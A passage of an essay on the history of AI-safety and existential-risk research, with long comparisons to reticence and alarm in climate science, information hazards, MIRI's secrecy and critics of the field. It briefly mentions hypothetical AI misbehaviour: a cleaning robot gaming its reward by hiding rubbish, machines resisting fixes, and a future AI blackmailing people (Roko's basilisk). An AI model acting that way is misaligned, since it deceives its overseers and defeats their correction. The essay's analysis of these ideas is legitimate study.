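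Working at a smaller scale made it much easier to see why obvious solutions fail. If the designers try to protect the vase by penalising the robot for any difference between the room now and the room when it started, the robot will try to stop other people from changing anything. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

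Another idea was to penalise the robot for having too much influence. One measure of influence is empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choice of action could carry about what happens next. If the robot can either press a button or leave it alone, that choice carries at most one bit, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes, so the measure would not reflect how much power the robot has. A robot penalised for influence might also smash the vase now so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later. An engineer can check these objections without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

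Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments, such as building a speech recogniser that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers could test it on noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents, where existing systems made mistakes while reporting high confidence. Ng had said he couldn't see how to do this kind of work.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes its research from the work of the people who had raised the alarm. Its survey of related work lists the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and describes MIRI's research as more philosophical. But two of the six co-authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and the paper credits an informal discussion of "low impact" agents to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The distinction was more about methods than people. The co-authors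 also acknowledged that some of their own proposals were preliminary, so they weren't holding the futurists to a standard of rigour they claimed to have met themselves.

The paper was well received. MIT Technology Review described it as a "middle way", at a time when some experts thought speculation about superintelligence was harming AI. Amodei was surprised at how sensibly journalists reported it. Etzioni, who had used the phrase "Frankenstein complex", told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought earlier warnings had put Etzioni off mainly because they were so vague about what to do.

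It is harder to say how many recruits the paper won. Two months after it appeared, Amodei said that several people had told him they wanted to work on these problems, and that the share of AI researchers doing so was higher than a year earlier. He gave no figures, and Musk's grants and the rapid progress in AI could explain much of the increase. MIRI moved towards the mainstream. In a talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI researcher presented a new agenda based on the assumption that future AI might resemble existing machine learning systems.

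### Did they change the subject?

Amodei's defence of this approach was scientific and didn't depend on public relations. He told Seth Baum in an interview that science had benefited a lot from the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a fault in a system, tests for it, finds that the suspicion was only partly right, and tries again. Nobody can do this with a machine that doesn't exist. He accepted that extreme scenarios might eventually arise and was glad that somebody was thinking about them, so he called his disagreement with the AI safety community "more tactical". If the same faults appear in weak and strong systems, people who learn to fix them in cleaning robots will be better prepared for later systems, and the work will be useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

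Conn noticed that researchers at four White House meetings on AI in 2016 kept insisting that they didn't want to talk about long-term dangers. Yet when they described their own work, they brought up control and transparency, which would matter even more in advanced systems, so they were already working on some of the problems that superintelligence might cause.

When Khatchadourian asked Bostrom about AI researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, Bostrom said, "My fear is that it would swallow up the concerns for the longer term," but conceded that it might be useful to build bridges. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky complained much more bluntly that people in AI safety chose problems where they could expect to succeed and made little progress on the ones that might kill everybody.

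The complaint is partly about whether lessons from weak systems carry over. If a cleaning robot hides rubbish in a cupboard, its owner can look in the cupboard, fix the reward and try again. But if Yudkowsky is right that fixes will stop working once a machine is strong enough to resist them, Amodei's feedback loop could work for years and then fail when it matters most. Yudkowsky had no experiment that could replace that feedback loop, though.

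The complaint is also about what the public would learn. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge" and didn't try to estimate it. They mentioned deliberate misuse only as a related topic, didn't ask whether companies should slow down, and cited Bostrom's book for the extreme scenarios. Those were reasonable limits for a technical paper, but the omissions matter much more for a government. The paper's examples of vases and wet mops give an official good reason to pay for research and perhaps to write some safety standards, but if the official hears that the same faults carry a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, they have to consider whether to let anyone build the machine.

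## Caution and alarm in climate science

Climate scientists who predict how fast the sea will rise can find out within their own careers whether they were right, unlike people who warn about superintelligence. Climate science therefore offers the best evidence on how the fear of seeming alarmist affects findings. Sceptics have accused climate scientists of alarmism for decades, and some of the scientists think the accusation has helped make them too reticent.

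### Hansen and the glaciologists

James Hansen, who ran NASA's climate institute in New York, told Congress in the late 1980s that global warming had begun. He later testified in a case that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator, saying the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern among glaciologists in conversations and emails.

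In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) argued that "scientific reticence" kept scientists quiet about the danger of rising seas. Journals more readily accept papers that are cautious and full of caveats, he wrote, and caution also helps scientists' careers. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, before anyone knew who was right. After Hansen published a paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy criticised the paper and reversed a decision to fund his research.

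These are Hansen's recollections alone, and he admitted that he couldn't see how to prove that reticence existed. His best evidence came from a scientific conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in the late 1980s. Participants told a reporter that most of them would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there. It bothered them that Hansen was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves".

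### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), the historians of science Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes, the social scientist Jessica O'Reilly and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer looked for a wider pattern, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They collected published comparisons of projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, with what then happened. Brysse and O'Reilly also interviewed scientists who worked on the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

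The comparisons mostly showed that projections had underestimated the changes. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, though permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. But temperature rose about as fast as expected, and the first IPCC report, in 1990, had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. The sample is also small, several of the comparisons used overlapping data, and much of the evidence of underestimation comes from sea level.

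One of their two detailed cases shows what happens to scientists who overestimate a danger. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign of severe ozone loss once sunlight returns. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds where the key reactions take place didn't form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole did open over the Arctic in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell.

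Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the ozone hole over Antarctica, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than those in its report. He thought the scientists were protecting their credibility.

Brysse and colleagues doubt that fear of attack is the whole explanation, because the IPCC draws on scientists from all over the world and the pattern began before some of the best-known attacks. They think the norms of science matter more. Scientists learn to be restrained and unemotional, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic result, which provokes emotion, than for a dull one. Statistical convention has a similar effect. Researchers who require 95 per cent confidence before announcing an effect seldom report false ones, but they miss some real effects.

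Palaeontologists resisted the idea that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party cared about the answer. One of them, Dale Russell, wrote that his colleagues favoured hypotheses that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

A post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) instead attributes the same examples to scientists' preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The post also complains that talk of reticence lets people dismiss any scientist who contradicts "a particularly exciting doomsday mechanism". The ice sheets allow a rough test of the two explanations.

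### What the 2007 range left out

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land ends up in the ocean. Ice sheets lose ice partly by melting at the surface, which scientists could calculate reasonably well in 2007, and partly by sliding into the sea. Observers had recently seen glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica speed up, and existing models couldn't account for it.

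The IPCC (2007) projected that by the 2090s the sea would be 18 to 59 cm higher than in the 1980s and 1990s. It assumed that the recent acceleration in ice flow would keep adding water at a constant rate, which came to about 3.5 cm over 110 years. It also calculated that if the flow increased in step with temperature, the sea would rise by up to another 17 cm in the highest emissions scenario, bringing the top of the range to about 76 cm. The IPCC printed the 17 cm in the same table but left it out of the total because it couldn't say how likely the extra rise was. Richard Alley, a lead author, said that many people had wanted an extrapolation, but "we dug our heels in".

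Hansen objected that the public would take the range for a complete forecast. It even looked like good news, because the 2001 range, the IPCC noted, had run from 9 to 88 cm. Journalists reported that scientists had reduced their estimates, but the 2001 range would have been similar if the IPCC had treated uncertainty in the same way.

The authors also considered the possibility that the acceleration was temporary, which would have lowered the total by 2 cm, and left that out too. They applied the same rule to a reassuring possibility and an alarming one, which supports the explanation on RealClimate. But the alarming correction was up to eight times as large, so leaving both out skewed the range low. They considered calling the range a probable lower bound, which would still have let them keep to what they could calculate, but decided against it. That decision fits the idea of least drama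 better.

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how successive IPCC reports dealt with uncertainty in sea-level projections. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely rise by 2100 under very high emissions at 63 to 101 cm, and added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

| IPCC report | Rise by about 2100, across all scenarios | Rapid loss of ice |
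|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Left out; "very unlikely" this century |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Left out of the total; likelihood unknown |
| 2013 | 28–98 cm | Could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Could add more than a metre under high emissions |

For the highest-emissions scenarios, the bottom of the 2021 range is above the top of the 2007 range. The reports used different scenarios, dates and definitions of a range, but those differences don't explain the gap.

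### What the sea did

For a middling scenario, the middle of the 2007 projections' range was 12 cm of sea level rise from all land ice by the 2090s, including 11.5 cm from glaciers outside the ice sheets. Greenland and Antarctica together were projected to add almost nothing, because in the models, extra snowfall thickened the Antarctic ice. According to Stokes (2025), a glaciologist at Durham University, the two ice sheets have already added almost 2.5 cm since the 1990s.

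Hansen missed in the other direction. To show what acceleration could do, he supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm in the decade from 2005 and that the amount would double every ten years:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 cm by 2095

Half of those five metres would arrive in the last decade. Hansen said he couldn't prove the doubling time but was confident it gave a far better estimate than a straight line. On his schedule, the ice sheets should have added 2 cm between 2015 and 2025, or 2 mm a year. Stokes puts the current loss at about 370 billion tonnes of ice a year, which raises the sea by roughly 1 mm. Hansen had already estimated the ice sheets' contribution at close to 1 mm a year in 2007. Twenty years is too short to show what the ice will do by 2100, but so far a constant rate would have been more accurate than Hansen's doubling.

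Some older projections were fairly accurate overall. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by almost 8 cm in thirty years, and it rose by 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the projection underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated something else by more than 1 cm, and the two errors partly offset each other in the total.

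More recent projections show less sign of the bias. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* compares the IPCC's 2013 projections with observations from 2007 to 2018 and finds them "highly consistent". *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (2026) finds that regional projections tend to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water. Some scientists still expect underestimates. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers warn that ice-sheet models can't adequately capture some processes. They may be right about 2100, but for the period that can already be checked, the underestimates were mainly in the earlier reports.

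### Too little study of high warming, or too much

Scientists can also understate a danger by not studying it. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and concluded that researchers understood such outcomes poorly. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Climate change* (2022), Luke Kemp, who worked at the university's centre CSER, called ignoring the worst cases "naive risk-management at best and fatally foolish at worst". The group expected 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100 on the world's current path. They calculated that by 2070 two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. They wanted more research on mass deaths and on how food shortages, wars and other crises might set each other off, and they asked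 the IPCC for a special report on catastrophe.

Some evidence suggested that climate research neglected high levels of warming. In 2021 Florian Jehn and others counted how often IPCC reports mention different temperatures and compared the counts with how likely each level of warming was. Warming of 3°C or more came up less often than its likelihood warranted. Brysse and colleagues had given an earlier example. A large set of simulations in 2005 implied a nearly 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 8°C, but the most comprehensive study of the effects of high warming looked at 4°C.

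That example now looks weak. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause between 2 and 5°C of warming, which leaves only about one chance in twenty of more than 5°C. Scientists who didn't pursue the possibility of 8°C therefore missed little.

The case for studying 6°C is better. In *Climate Shock* (2015), the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman estimated that 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide would carry roughly a one in ten chance of more than 6°C of warming in the long run. That concentration is about 1.3 doublings of the pre-industrial level of about 280, so 6°C would require about 4.5°C of warming per doubling. On the IPCC's 2021 figures, the chance of at least that much warming per doubling is between 5 and 17 per cent, so one in ten still looks reasonable if carbon dioxide reaches that level.

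In *Nature* in January 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the use of RCP8.5, the highest of the standard emissions scenarios. Its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual". Coal use would have to rise about fivefold by 2100 to reach it. Hausfather and Peters thought that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming by then, compared with nearly 5°C in the scenario. Presenting the higher figure as the expected outcome overstates the harm, and they worried that it could make the problem look hopeless.

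They have mostly won this argument. Kopp and colleagues write that current policies lead to emissions "well below" those in the scenario's successor, SSP5-8.5. For the last two decades of this century, the IPCC's 2021 report gives 3.3 to 5.7°C of warming under that scenario and 2.1 to 3.5°C under an intermediate one. The report did not assess how likely its scenarios were.

Christopher Schwalm and others defended RCP8.5 later in 2020, on the grounds that total emissions since 2005 had followed it to within 1 per cent. But the scenarios had barely diverged by then, so the match is very weak evidence about emissions in 2100. In 2013, Brysse and colleagues had used a similar match, with some hesitation, as evidence that scientists underestimate climate change.

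Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* in 2022 that researchers already studied extreme scenarios too much. They had a point about the figure of two billion people, which assumes high emissions and rapid population growth. But their complaint is compatible with the paper's, because researchers repeatedly ran the highest scenario to estimate changes in things like crop yields and flooding, and few went on to ask whether governments would collapse.

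Temperature projections have not been consistently too high or too low. Hausfather and three colleagues tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after an adjustment for actual emissions. The newest models are on average more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the IPCC's best estimate, and some project too much warming. The IPCC corrected for this in 2021 by using observations. A researcher who combines the raw output of the models that warm the most with the highest emissions scenario will exaggerate warming in two ways.

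The direction of the error depends on the topic, and perhaps on which models and scenarios researchers have available. Researchers left out sliding ice when they had no good model of it, which made the result too low. Many of them also used an extreme scenario that was included in the standard set, and the result was too high.

### Schneider's dilemma

Sceptics who think climate scientists exaggerate deliberately often quote one of them, Stephen Schneider, as saying that he and his colleagues had to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. He did say this, but the quotation leaves out part of his statement.

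Schneider said that scientists are ethically bound to tell the whole truth, including "the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who want a better world, which for him meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. That requires public support, which depends on media coverage, and dramatic claims get more coverage. He called the conflict a "double ethical bind" and said no formula could solve it. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

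Schneider later explained that he had been criticising sound-bite journalism, because nobody on television gets enough time to give all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He advised colleagues to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write longer articles and books for people who wanted the details.

The full passage shows that Schneider wasn't recommending dishonesty, but it doesn't settle what to do when being honest and being effective conflict. Someone who hears only the interview gains nothing from caveats in a book. Still, the conflict is often smaller than he suggested, because stating the odds takes no longer than exaggerating them.

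### Nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, the astronomer who had rescued SETI's funding, was much less reticent. In 1983 he and four colleagues calculated how smoke from burning cities and forests would affect the climate. They found that after a war with several thousand megatons of explosives, the smoke could block most of the sunlight and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. About a hundred scientists reviewed the work at a private meeting that April. Sagan then described it on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers. The paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, so millions of people could read the conclusion nearly eight weeks before most scientists could check the calculation.

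The first nuclear winter calculation was crude because it left out the oceans, which store heat, and the winds, which move it around. Schneider and his colleague Starley Thompson used a model that included both and found much milder cooling. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", though they still expected serious damage. Schneider was evidently willing to argue against a scary scenario when the evidence for it weakened.

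In January 1991, shortly before Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, Sagan warned that smoke from such fires could rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. The fires darkened the sky over the Gulf and cooled the region, but most of the smoke stayed too low to spread far, and it did not damage Asia's harvests. Sagan later listed the prediction among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

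The Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because smoke from a burning city might rise much higher than smoke from a burning well. In 2007, Alan Robock and others found with a modern climate model that a full-scale nuclear war could cool the planet by 7 or 8°C for years. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but Sagan may have been closer than Schneider to the truth about nuclear war. His failed prediction about Kuwait nevertheless gave critics an easy reason to dismiss nuclear winter.

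The bold approach of Sagan's group did have an advantage over the IPCC's approach in 2007. The group published specific numbers and the assumptions behind them, so within three years other scientists could show which assumptions mattered. Sagan's group could have published these without also publicizing the work in *Parade*.

### Lessons for a field without observations

Researchers found the errors about ice by measuring ice, but nobody can check predictions of human extinction that way. The record on sea level is therefore no evidence that warnings about AI are too weak. The pressures on researchers may also differ. Brysse and colleagues thought that scientific norms and outside critics both pushed climate scientists toward caution. AI researchers may feel similar pressure, but many existential risk researchers chose their subject because they were already worried about it, which could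 push them toward alarm.

The secret ballot at Amherst is more useful because an anonymous survey can measure the gap that reticence leaves between what people believe and what they say in public, before the outcome is known. The survey can't show whether the private beliefs are correct. Hansen was more candid than his colleagues about the ice sheets, but his doubling schedule has been too high so far.

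How researchers present what they can't estimate also matters, because readers tend to treat a missing number as zero. Caveats offer little protection against misreading. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that had used the IPCC's 2013 sea-level figures without an IPCC author to explain them. The IPCC meant its "likely" range to have about a two in three chance of being right. Four of the assessments took it to mean 90 per cent, one took it to mean at least 66 per cent, and none read it as intended. In 2021 the IPCC gave a range for the processes it understood fairly well and, separately, a much higher figure in which it had low confidence. Someone estimating the risk from AI could likewise give one figure for the failures they can describe in detail and another that allows for the rest.

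NASA's 1992 warning suggests a last precaution, which is to state the conditions a forecast depends on. The scientists were right about the chemistry but misjudged the weather, and a forecast that said "if the cold lasts into March" would still have been correct after the warm spell. Warnings about AI also depend on conditions, such as how fast the systems improve and whether developers can correct them. A researcher who states those conditions in advance lets other people check them long before the catastrophe would arrive.

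## What the strategies cost in openness

Other scientists could find the faults in the first nuclear winter calculation because Carl Sagan's group had published its assumptions. Existential risk researchers have sometimes kept their work to themselves, and they have given a reason that climate scientists rarely need, which is that the work might be dangerous. Critics suspect them of hiding things that would merely make them look bad, and of ignoring anyone outside their own circle. People often run these complaints together, but each needs its own test:

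- Dangerous information: can the people holding it back say what kind of harm somebody could do with it that they couldn't do already? If so, they should also be willing to show it to a trusted outsider and to publish the harmless parts.
- Embarrassing information: would they still hold it back if it made them look good?
- Outsiders who go unheard: does an argument get the same reception from a stranger as from a colleague, and do strangers' objections ever change a decision? A group can fail this test without having any secrets.

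When researchers withhold information because they say it is dangerous, outsiders cannot easily check the claim without seeing the information. Researchers can therefore cite danger to hide something embarrassing, and they may do so sincerely. If they believe their field could prevent human extinction, they may reason that anything that damages its reputation makes extinction more likely. By that reasoning, a hostile paper or an old email threatens humanity, which makes it hard to distinguish protecting humanity from protecting themselves.

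### What counts as an information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the field its vocabulary for this subject. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and listed several ways it can arise. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a "data hazard". The bare idea that a fission bomb is possible is an "idea hazard", because a capable physicist can work out the rest. Pointing out which of many published methods would kill the most people creates an "attention hazard", even if all of them are already in a library.

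Bostrom also included much milder harms, such as the "spoiler hazard". His father used to avoid the news so that he could watch a football match later without knowing the score, but his grandfather always gave it away. An "embarrassment hazard" is the risk that people will suffer distress or lose reputation when embarrassing facts about them come out. A company that hides its losses and a laboratory that hides the genome of a virus are therefore both managing information hazards. This breadth is harmless in a catalogue, but when someone calls a document an "infohazard", readers can't tell from the word whether it could kill people or only embarrass its author.

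Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, and he didn't recommend secrecy as a general policy. He noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so tend to see publication as a threat. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

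Privacy can also improve a discussion. Bostrom cited a study which found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts of their meetings would be published. This supports keeping individual remarks private, as the organisers promised to do at Puerto Rico, but not keeping the conclusions private as well.

### The basilisk

The year before, Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn attention to an idea by trying to suppress it, as the British government had done with *Spycatcher*. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known about existential risks but hadn't given all their spare money to reduce them.

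The argument relied on a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky had proposed for cases where one agent's decision matches another's. Suppose two identical copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if neither does, each gets $1. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets $15. Under the standard theory, each copy should refuse because refusing pays more whatever the other does, so each gets $1. Under Yudkowsky's theory, each copy recognises that the other will make the same choice, so both cooperate and each gets $10.

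The copies don't have to communicate, or even exist at the same time. Roko suggested that a future AI could use this kind of link to blackmail people living now, if they could predict its behaviour well enough to know about the threat. Just reading the argument might then put someone in danger, so people named it after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

Other users mostly rejected the argument. By the time the AI exists, people have already donated or not, and punishing anyone would use resources and gain it nothing. Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, not as a way to raise money.

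Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in a furious comment, partly in capital letters. He then deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. *Roko's basilisk*, a history on LessWrong's own wiki, concedes that the ban had the opposite of its intended effect. Contributors to RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, assumed that Yudkowsky had banned the argument because LessWrong's users believed it, and the ban kept those users from explaining on LessWrong that they didn't. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* brought the argument to a much larger audience, calling it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

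Yudkowsky probably deleted Roko's post because he feared it would do harm, not because it embarrassed him. At the time, he said that the post might give people nightmares (Roko had said that someone at the Singularity Institute was already having them) and might give a superintelligence a motive for blackmail. Anyone who only wanted to protect the site's image would have deleted the post quietly. He later said that he had never thought Roko's argument was right, but had feared that somebody might find a version that worked.

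The ban was a poor way to handle danger, though. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to expose themselves to such blackmail even if they tried. Once other sites had described the argument, the ban could hardly protect anyone from it, and mainly kept people who had rejected the argument from saying so. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so Roko's post wasn't one if Yudkowsky was right that the argument was false.

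### MIRI stops publishing

Eight years later Yudkowsky's institute adopted a much broader policy of secrecy. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which several of its staff wrote and its director Nate Soares endorsed, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. The policy covered a programme, begun in 2017, that sought an alternative to the methods used to train neural networks, so that people could understand an AI's workings from the start.

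MIRI explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop programs that recognise cats in photographs, though the theory can't do this by itself. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own ideas would resemble in five or ten years, so it preferred to wait before publishing them, possibly for a very long time.

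The worry also affected the research. Soares and others had noticed that they were avoiding ideas they might later have to suppress. They reported thinking more freely when they met in closed rooms and agreed not to share anything outside.

Several of MIRI's other reasons had nothing to do with danger. The institute was in a hurry, and writing papers took time. Outsiders who read the papers often misunderstood them. It also said researchers would make faster progress without "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". MIRI was open about these reasons and about the drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, it would get less scientific feedback, and donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money. It thought it could now accept these drawbacks because money was less scarce than before and other people were doing the outreach.

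MIRI had more than one reason for withholding results, and outsiders could not tell which applied to a particular result. It might be withholding a theorem because it would help someone build a dangerous machine, or because nobody had found time to write it up. Some good ideas are hard to justify to outsiders, as are most bad ones, but trying to justify an idea helps researchers find out whether it is good.

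In December 2020 Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The institute expected to spend a little over $7.4 million that year on all its activities, and $4.38 million of its income had come from Open Philanthropy. It had published some other research, such as a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole.

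An organisation that cared mainly about its image would not have announced this so plainly, so the policy does well on the test for embarrassment. The harm it did is harder to judge. If the flaw was in the theory, an outside critic might have found it in 2018. Ambitious research often fails even when it is published, and MIRI's earlier published agenda hadn't solved the alignment problem either. But Soares had three possible explanations for the failure and no way to choose between them, and a fresh reader is most useful in that situation. Other researchers also learned that something hadn't worked without learning what it was, so they don't know what to avoid.

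MIRI has since become much more outspoken about the danger. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts policy and communications ahead of research and calls honesty a good default. This is consistent with its 2018 policy, since an organization can withhold technical results while speaking openly about how dangerous the technology would be. Whether researchers in general were as candid about the size of the danger is a separate question from whether they published their technical results.

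### Cremer and Kemp

The best-known complaint about how the field treats its critics came from two researchers who worked in it, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of CSER. In December 2021 they posted a paper criticising what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. That approach combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

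Cremer and Kemp point out in the published version of *Democratising Risk* (2024) that few people hold these views. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes, and total utilitarians are only some of those. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 who answered were men. Most of the research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from a few very rich donors.

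Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular philosophy may be correct, but they object to letting a small and unusual group decide which risks everyone else should run, especially because the group's advice could do harm. They want researchers to study extinction separately from what a good future would be, to borrow methods from disaster research, and to let the public help judge the resulting policies.

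In an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the paper's title, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disagreements over whether to publish at all, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the people they criticised would be upset. She said that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared offending funders.

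This is testimony from one side. Cremer named nobody and published no messages, so readers can't check who said what. She also said that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

Two funders replied underneath. Nick Beckstead, a longtermist grantmaker, wrote that criticism of this kind wouldn't count against anyone in his funding decisions. Holden Karnofsky said he was glad the paper was out, and that whoever had predicted an angry reaction from funders hadn't been speaking for Open Philanthropy. Kemp continued to work at CSER, led the *Climate Endgame* paper the following year, and published the criticism with Cremer in a collection that CSER researchers edited.

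None of this suggests that the field punished Kemp, although a public promise can't rule out quieter forms of disfavour. The fear did harm whether or not it was justified, because a mentor who expects funders to retaliate gives students the same advice either way. Most students who took that advice would never write a post about it. If Cremer's account is accurate, the objections she met were mainly about money and hurt feelings. Her post also asked the movement to "stop classifying everything as info hazards", spread its money among more funders, pay for critical work and protect whistleblowers.

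Readers' responses were mixed and often careful. One reader accepted most of the central claims and said that Cremer's experience made the field's apparent agreement less convincing, but thought that most recent work on the long-term future didn't depend on the techno-utopian assumptions. Cremer and Kemp partly protect themselves from this objection by calling the approach an "ideal type", which individual authors need not accept in full, but that also makes it hard to tell how many people the criticism applies to. The reader also noticed that Cremer and Kemp were inconsistent in objecting to the overuse of information hazards while criticising Bostrom for discussing reasons in favour of totalitarian measures, a discussion that an open field would also have to allow.

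The fear is hard to measure, as a later argument on the forum shows. A group of anonymous critics said it was keeping deep criticism from appearing. A researcher in the movement asked for examples other than Cremer and Kemp. The critics replied that there would naturally be few, since frightened people don't publish. Their reply is logically sound, but critics could say the same about a community where nobody was afraid. Researchers could use an anonymous survey, like the secret ballot somebody suggested to the climate scientists at Amherst, to ask people whether they had dropped a criticism and why.

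### How a community certifies itself

Other researchers have looked for causes that don't require suppression. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied AI safety as an "epistemic culture", meaning the practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides whom to believe. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) traces how people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety merged into one community, then examines four things that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

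They contend that these practices reinforce one another. A student might read career advice that recommends AI safety, join a forum to learn about it, write posts that experienced members like, and use that reputation to get a grant. Voting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum strengthens the effect, because well-regarded users' votes can count for more than newcomers' votes. Latour and Woolgar found that brain scientists similarly turned credibility into grants and grants into papers. An AI safety researcher could complete much of the cycle without persuading anyone who didn't already share the community's concerns.

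Prizes can attract disagreement, but their funders still decide what deserves to win. In September 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the risk from AI. This was an unusually large sum for a funder to offer for criticism of its own views. But entrants had to address the probabilities the fund had chosen, so a sociologist who thought the fund was asking the wrong question had little reason to enter. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's business two months later.

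Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, described a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims" when it announced a talk by Ahmed. Members who believe they are trying to save the world together may find a colleague's forecast more credible because they admire the colleague's motives. However, Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, such as cancer research or the sociology of science.

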